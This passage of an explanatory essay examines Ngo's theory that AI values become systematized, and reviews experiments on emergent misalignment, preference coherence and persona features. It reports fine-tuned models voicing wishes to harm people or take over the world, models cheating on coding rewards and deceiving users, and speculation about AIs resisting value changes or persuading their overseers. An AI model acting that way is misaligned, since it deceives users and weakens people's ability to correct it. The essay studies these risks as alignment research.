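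A goal about "air" would face a milder version of the problem. Air turned out to be a mixture, mostly of nitrogen and oxygen, so the agent would have to decide whether slightly different proportions still count as air. It might switch to caring about gases in general. These examples make it plausible that learning can change goals. But they don't suggest that the changes lead towards squiggles, because a person who gives up on reaching the edge of the earth and takes up space travel still wants something other people can understand.

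Another commenter pointed out that more intelligent creatures seem to have more complex goals. A dog wants more things than a single-celled paramecium does, and people want more things than dogs do. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most of us couldn't state. One possible answer is that Tao's many goals serve a few simple values, such as curiosity. This answer works less well for the dog, which seems to enjoy play and company for their own sake, whereas a paramecium presumably enjoys neither. The commenter who gave the example of even numbers added that growing wiser had made them appreciate how complicated their own values were.

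Squiggles also may not be simple from an AI's point of view. One commenter noted that an AI takes in digital inputs and produces digital outputs, so a goal about those might be much simpler for it than a goal about how to arrange matter across the universe.

Yudkowsky commented that it doesn't matter whether squiggles are small or simple. They could be giant mechanical clocks, as long as they had no value even from a very broad-minded point of view. He expects them to be small because, if each object scores one point, an agent gets the most points by using as few resources as it can on each one, just as people buy cookies that cost a dollar rather than a hundred thousand dollars.

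Ngo asked how likely it was that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value small squiggles. Yudkowsky said he had never considered the question and guessed about one in four, though he thought this could be wrong by a factor of ten or even a hundred in either direction. He also wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals were far more complicated than a human's, perhaps because gradient descent had given it many preferences and some of them survived when it reflected on them. So you can share Yudkowsky's fear of AI without believing that its goals will become simple.

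### What Ngo kept of the argument

Ngo raised further objections in a follow-up post. The first was that a compressed mind can be slow. All of chemistry follows in principle from the Standard Model, which describes the known particles and most of the forces between them, but deriving it from there each time would take too long. A park ranger who learns about evolution still remembers facts about the park's animals. The theory organizes those facts and helps the ranger predict what a newly arrived species will do.

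Ngo therefore replaced simplicity with what he calls systematicity. A mind is more systematic if its representations form a hierarchy in which the lower ones could be derived from simple ones at the top. He thinks more intelligent minds will tend to be more systematic, but admits he can't show this rigorously. The change makes his argument more plausible, because an AI with plenty of memory can be systematic without discarding anything. It also means that if an AI ended up with squiggles as its goal, they would be the value at the top of the hierarchy, and all the AI's knowledge of human life would still be stored underneath.

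Ngo also considers whether beliefs might become systematic while goals stayed as they were. He thinks this is unlikely, partly because beliefs and goals aren't sharply distinct. Wanting something is a lot like believing it would be good. An agent that pursues its goals hard will also keep running into cases its old categories don't cover, and a general principle helps most in those cases.

Humans might be able to stop the process before it reached squiggles, using methods such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Ngo thought this might well work but didn't want to rely on it. He was more interested in the possibility that AIs themselves would resist the process, because an AI that let its goals change would undermine its current ones. It might even accept being less intelligent to keep them. This argument doesn't get weaker as AIs get smarter, although such resistance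 would preserve bad goals as well as good ones.

### A mind as a coalition

Ngo built on this idea in *Coalitional agency* (2024). A mind can't simply freeze its goals, because its concepts change as it learns. He gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get their soul into heaven and keep it out of hell. Suppose they become much smarter and conclude that souls, heaven and hell don't exist. They could go on acting as if God existed, but that would take more and more convoluted hypotheticals. A more sensible response would be to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive. Ngo wanted a theory of how such a mind trades off keeping its goals against making them more systematic.

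Ngo makes three assumptions. The first is that we can treat an agent's goals as smaller agents inside it, which understand their situation and try to preserve themselves. The second is that the agent also has a goal of systematizing its goals, and that this goal bargains with the others over how they develop. The third is that outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, though they affect each goal's bargaining power and how easily the goals can make binding agreements.

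In Ngo's account, a mind's early goals matter a great deal. Even a fairly "dumb" goal could keep its influence as other goals became more sophisticated, if it secured that influence early enough. Ngo says his own childhood goals still affect what he does. Squiggle maximizers would be a limiting case, in which the goal of systematizing has become strong enough to override everything else. A goal that humans approve of might also gain influence because it could warn them about the other goals, even if it never did.

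Ngo concedes that all of this is speculative. Researchers still debate how well whole AIs understand their situation, and saying that parts of an AI understand it is a stronger claim. He finds that claim plausible for large parts, such as a broad worldview, and less plausible for smaller ones. Gradient descent might also change a network regardless of any bargain between the goals inside it. But Ngo thinks AIs will eventually be able to influence their own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading the people in charge.

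The agreements may be the weakest point. Suppose an AI promises to respect one of its early goals, then finds that the promise rested on a mistake and that keeping it would mean giving up much of what it now values. No court will enforce the promise. Some decision theorists argue that an agent should keep a promise if others relied on a good prediction of whether it would, but the AI's earlier version would usually have been too simple to make such a prediction. Ngo's tentative answer is that an agent that breaks its past self's promises has no reason to expect its future self to keep the promises it makes now, so many agents might settle on a norm of loyalty to themselves. But a future version could still decide that a particular promise was a special case. Ngo describes finding out whether such a norm exists as a key aim of his research.

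In Ngo's view, an agent that becomes smarter and richer can more easily honour its old wishes, as when an adult does something they longed to do as a child. He hopes that AIs will treat humans in a similar way, but warns against wishful thinking. A commenter noted that some historical empires grew by letting the peoples who joined them keep their customs, but saw no guarantee that a coalition of this kind would respect human values any more than we respect the values of ants.

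In March 2025 Ngo outlined how to work towards a more formal theory. He wanted a single mathematical account of how agents understand and influence the world. It would be scale-free, meaning that it would apply to the parts of a mind as well as to the whole. He thought the best existing candidates were expected utility maximization and active inference, in which an agent acts to make the world match its predictions. He found neither fully satisfactory and proposed an approach based on coalitional agency.

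Ngo has also described centralized agents as more efficient, and distributed agents, whose parts are more independent, as better at coping with surprises. An ideal coalitional agent would have both strengths. Wei Dai thought that separate agents might instead bargain once, all adopt the same compromise values, and then outcompete everyone else because they would have no reason to lie to one another. If the goals inside a single mind did this, the coalition would become a system with one set of values. Ngo replied that agents with the same values may still not trust each other, because each may be unsure what the others really want.

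The coalition idea resembles shard theory, which treats an AI's motives as separate drives, or "shards", that particular contexts activate. Ngo is sympathetic to the theory but thinks its supporters neglect how much the balance between shards can change. Negotiation could leave some shards with almost no power, as happens to honesty when the person in his first example becomes a utilitarian. So he is sceptical of the argument that shards make AI very unlikely to be dangerous. The balance of power could also shift within the coalitions he describes if their agreements turn out not to be binding.

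### From merged values to virtues

Ngo's *Aligning to Virtues* (2026) is about which values developers should aim for. He argues that an AI whose values are all about outcomes has an incentive to gain power, and will come into conflict with people who don't share those values or don't trust it. He thinks this is true even if the AI's values combine those of all humans. That seems less optimistic than his 2023 list, which included benevolence towards other agents among the helpful results.

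Ngo proposes giving AIs virtues such as honesty and kindness instead. One reason is that someone who judges acts by their consequences can reason their way into a white lie far more easily than someone strongly committed to honesty. He hopes that virtuous AIs would also find it easier to keep their values when people tried to train them to do harm. He therefore still worries about an AI reasoning its way out of its earlier values, and is looking for values that would resist this.

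Commenters doubted that virtues would be stable or clear enough. People may agree that honour is good but disagree completely about what it requires. Someone also asked whether AIs would still need values about outcomes. Ngo answered that it depends on your definitions, because anyone who loves another person will naturally want things to go well for them. But if love can lead an AI to care about outcomes, those outcomes could become what it mainly values. Ngo also accepts that virtues leave an AI more room for judgement, which makes it harder for developers to tell whether they have succeeded.

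## Do AI systems show value systematization?

If AI systems systematize their values, experiments should be able to show it in three ways. More capable models should have more consistent preferences. Training should tend to favour a broad value over a narrow one when both fit the data equally well. And something a model once valued for its own sake should become a means to another goal, so that the model drops it in new situations where it doesn't serve that goal.

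Ngo's theory differs from others in claiming that a value can change from an end into a means, and as of December 2026 no published experiment seems to test this directly. An experimenter could train a model to be honest even when honesty has bad consequences, then train it further on examples in which honesty is good because it promotes welfare. At several points, the experimenter could test whether the model would tell a lie that promotes welfare. Ngo's theory predicts that the model would refuse at first and tell the lie later, but would still tell the truth wherever lying did no good. If it also told pointless lies, it would just have lost its honesty. The existing experiments mostly concern coherence and breadth.

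### Do preferences become more coherent?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They had 23 language models choose between two outcomes at a time, answering only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order, in case a model's answer depended on which outcome came first.

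They then looked for utilities that would predict the choices. Each outcome gets a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ², because a model may choose differently when asked again. The probability that the model chooses *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal curve. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the parrot has a mean of 1, the property right has a mean of 0, and both have a variance of 0.5. The model should then choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

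These utilities predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. Larger models also had fewer cyclic preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. In the largest models, the probability of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1%, whereas coin flips would produce one a quarter of the time. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

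But coherent preferences needn't be simple. The method gives every outcome its own utility, so a model with 500 unrelated likes and dislikes could be as coherent as one that cared only about welfare. To show systematization, you would have to find a short principle that predicts most of the 500 utilities, and predicts them better in more capable models. Mazeika and colleagues found that a linear formula applied to a model's internal activations could predict its utilities, more accurately in larger models. This suggests that the utilities depend on features that many outcomes share, but the formula has thousands of terms, so it isn't a simple value.

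The study also compared different models, much as Haidt compared different groups of people. It didn't follow one model as its preferences changed.

It is also unclear whether survey answers reveal values at all. A model with no view about parrots would still have to answer "A" or "B". Small changes in wording can also affect answers a lot. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, added random tokens (short pieces of text) to the ends of eight questions and gave them to four models that they had fine-tuned on harmful data. Depending on the tokens, the harmfulness of the answers varied by 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale, averaged over the questions. Those were open questions put to deliberately damaged models, so forced choices by ordinary models may be much steadier. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over several framings of each choice, which removes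 some of this noise.

### Means and ends in a model's choices

One experiment in *Utility Engineering* comes closer to Ngo's distinctive prediction. Mazeika and colleagues built 20 scenarios, each with two starting states and two final ones. In one, the first starting state led to the good ending 70% of the time, and the second led to it only 20% of the time. If a model cares about the starting states only for where they lead, then

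value of first state = 0.7 × good + 0.3 × bad,

value of second state = 0.2 × good + 0.8 × bad.

If the good ending is worth 10 and the bad one 0, the starting states should be worth 7 and 2. Larger models' utilities fitted this pattern better. The fit was poor when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, as you would expect if the models' preferences reflect how the world works.

So models seem to value some things as means. In Ngo's theory, some of those things also used to be ends. This experiment didn't look for that, but it could be adapted to do so. A model that also valued the first state for its own sake would put it above 7, say at 9. If researchers repeated the measurement during training, the extra 2 points should shrink towards zero as the model systematizes its values.

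### The "hot mess" results

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, seem at first to have found nearly the opposite of Mazeika and colleagues. They did the research through a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, and wanted to know whether AIs go wrong by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a mess. They usually gave a model the same question at least 30 times. Bias measures how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter:

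error = bias² + variance,

error-incoherence = variance / error.

A model that always gives the same wrong answer scores 0, and one whose mistakes are all inconsistent scores 1.

The team tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned more or took more actions. Larger Qwen3 models made less incoherent errors on easy questions and somewhat more incoherent errors on the hardest ones, although the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. In a separate experiment, small networks learned to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step to the lowest point of a curved surface. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance, so more of their remaining error was random.

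The word "incoherence" caused much of the argument that followed. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a small model has a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2, and a large model has 0.1 and 0.4. Error-incoherence is then 0.2 for the small model and 0.8 for the large one, even though the large model makes far smaller errors and has a fifth of the variance.

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the LessWrong user RobertM made the same point with a hypothetical model whose errors were tiny but almost entirely random. Such a model would have a high score but could still coherently pursue goals contrary to his interests. He also thought that most of the paper's experiments showed coherence staying the same or improving with model size, and that its abstract emphasised the exceptions.

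One of the paper's authors disagreed in the comments on RobertM's post, arguing that if a very capable model's mistakes are mostly random, its bad behaviour is less likely to be consistent across copies of the model or over time. The author added that a scheming AI's errors would count as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. But the authors agreed that "coherence" had confused readers and that some of their claims about superintelligence went too far. In their revised summary, they describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent.

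The link between longer reasoning and incoherence held up across every experiment, but it is hard to interpret. Models think longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more incoherent, though about equally accurate. *Another short critique of the Anthropic Hot Mess paper* suggests a different explanation: a short argument can make only a few of the possible answers look plausible, while a longer one can support more of them. The extra variation would then come from the questions rather than the models' goals. *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the measure combines problems with different causes and fixes.

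The two research programmes don't really contradict each other, because Mazeika and colleagues measured whether a model's choices fit a single ranking, while Hägele and colleagues measured whether its mistakes repeat. A person can have consistent tastes in art and still give a different wrong answer each time they try a hard physics problem. Hägele and colleagues also need to know the right answer in advance, so they can't easily measure the hidden or open-ended goals that Ngo worries about.

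One commenter on RobertM's post distinguished two things that "coherence" often means. An agent may have one well-defined goal, like a thermostat, or many complicated goals that don't undermine one another. Systematization should push an agent towards the first kind of coherence, but neither study measured how many values a model has.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow training

Emergent misalignment is the best evidence that training can favour something broad. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, such as saying it wanted to harm people or take over the world.

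In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Rewarding wrong answers in reinforcement learning had the same effect, even though a reward is only a number and contains much less information than thousands of written examples.

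The training data didn't require any of this, since a model could have learned only to give bad car advice. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues asked why this usually doesn't happen. They could get a model to learn only the narrow behaviour by penalising changes in its answers on other subjects. Without the penalty, it learned the general behaviour. The general behaviour fitted the training data better for a given amount of change to the weights, and was more robust when the researchers disturbed the model. This resembles the explanation of grokking in terms of smaller weights.

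The broad solution is also hard to avoid by adjusting the training schedule. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one subject. None improved the model's alignment without worsening its fit to the data.

Li and colleagues found that the breadth has limits. They gave fine-tuned models 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations and measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's internal representations. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. (They averaged the scores in groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of the network that worked best, so distance would predict the answer to any single prompt less well.) They also found that rewriting advice as code, or code as advice,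 while keeping the content the same cut the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. A model that had adopted a general aim of doing harm should be less affected by whether its training examples were written as code.

### A new value or a new character?

Even if the model does learn something broad, it may not be a value that grew out of its earlier ones. During their initial training, language models learn to imitate all sorts of people and fictional characters. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that later training mostly selects and refines one of these characters, the helpful assistant. Someone who secretly puts security holes in code is more likely to be malicious, so training on such code makes the assistant more like a malicious character.

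This explains why training on the same insecure code doesn't cause broad misalignment when the user's prompt explicitly asks for insecure code. The model is then following instructions, so writing the code is little evidence of the model's character.

Wang and colleagues looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They separated its activations into 2.1 million features, picked out 1,000 that had become more active after harmful fine-tuning, and found 10 that strongly controlled misalignment. The most powerful feature seemed to represent a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made misaligned models behave better. Some of the reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their reasoning.

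Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four models with publicly available weights. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. When they searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, they found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers based on them did. Perhaps the stories only teach a model about villains, while the questions and answers train it to respond as a villain would.

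Li and colleagues reject the idea of a general evil persona. When they told a model to be evil, the harmfulness of its answers showed no consistent relationship with distance from the training data, unlike in the fine-tuned models. They also tried to remove misalignment from a model trained on bad medical advice by suppressing a direction in its activations. Suppressing a direction taken from that same model cut the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but suppressing one taken from a model trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence against a single mechanism that makes any model evil in every context. The results are still compatible with a character that the model plays mainly in contexts similar to its training, which would also fit the experiments in which researchers turned persona features up and down.

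A change of character differs from what happens to Ngo's utilitarian, who still sees the point of honesty and can explain it in terms of welfare. Nothing in these experiments suggests that the misaligned models came to treat helpfulness as a special case of malice. The change is also easy to undo. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to fully suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code.

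Emergent misalignment supports one part of Ngo's theory. He measures simplicity by the concepts an agent already has, and a language model already has a detailed concept of a villain, so becoming more like one may take less change than learning to write bad code only for unsuspecting users. The same reasoning suggests that an AI would drift towards values that are common in human writing, which makes molecular squiggles look less likely. That might change if developers rely more on training after the model has learned from human writing. Anthropic's summary of the persona selection model notes that this later training grew substantially during 2025, and leaves open whether it gives models goals beyond those of the characters they play.

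### Do models try to keep their values?

Researchers have studied conservatism less. Mazeika and colleagues took pairs of outcomes that a model had ranked, described a future in which it would rank them in the opposite order, and measured how much the model favored that future. Larger models were more opposed to reversals of their strongest preferences.

Mazeika and colleagues caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes to their values. A model may also have learned the attitude from human writing, since most people wouldn't want their deepest preferences reversed either.

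The misaligned models may have given up their new behaviour so easily, after 200 harmless examples, because they were returning to older behaviour that had come from far more training. A conservative network should recover quickly if the assistant's original values were still largely intact. But the quick recovery could also be evidence against conservatism, if networks change their values easily in general. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could try to move a model to a third set of values, equally far from the original and misaligned ones, and see whether that took many more examples.

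### Have models grokked goodness?

Some people think systematization is already happening and is good news. The AI safety researcher davidad argued for this in a 2026 conversation with a sceptic named Gabriel, published as *Dialogue: Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?* He thinks that somewhere between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, models stopped merely mirroring human values and "grokked" what it means to be good. In his view, the most efficient way for an AI to become capable is to learn nearly all human concepts and correct them by finding more coherent explanations. This is close to Ngo's account, but davidad expects a better outcome.

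He cites emergent misalignment as support. If a little bad behaviour can spread widely, good behaviour might too. He accepts that models still often deceive their users, but attributes this mostly to reinforcement learning on programming tasks, which can reward cheating. He compares the models to a student who understands calculus but still makes mistakes in exams. Such a student makes different kinds of mistakes from one who has only memorised the methods, and improves faster with practice.

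Gabriel doesn't think any human or AI has discovered a single natural concept of goodness. He finds that models give contradictory moral answers depending on how you ask, and thinks it is easier for them to learn what people *believe* is good than what is good. He would be more impressed by progress on problems that people haven't solved, such as how to raise children well or settle lasting moral disputes. For his part, davidad predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032.

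The two also disagree about what counts as evidence. Much of davidad's evidence comes from long conversations with models, and he doesn't think question-and-answer benchmarks can capture what he has in mind. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences become more alike as the models get larger. They suspect the cause is overlapping training data, though you would expect the same result if the models were all converging on goodness. They also calculated from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which no plausible theory of goodness would support. GPT-4o is older than the models davidad finds most impressive, so the same test on newer models would be more informative.

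A commenter on the dialogue raised the more basic objection that a model may know what "good" means without caring about it. An AI that predicts people well needs an accurate concept of goodness whatever its own values are, just as a successful con artist needs to understand trust. Someone who talks to such a model for a thousand hours might learn only that it understands goodness. Gabriel made a similar point about davidad's advice to keep pushing back on a model's increasingly subtle deceptions. He said that if you eventually stop finding any, you have probably reached the limit of what you can notice.
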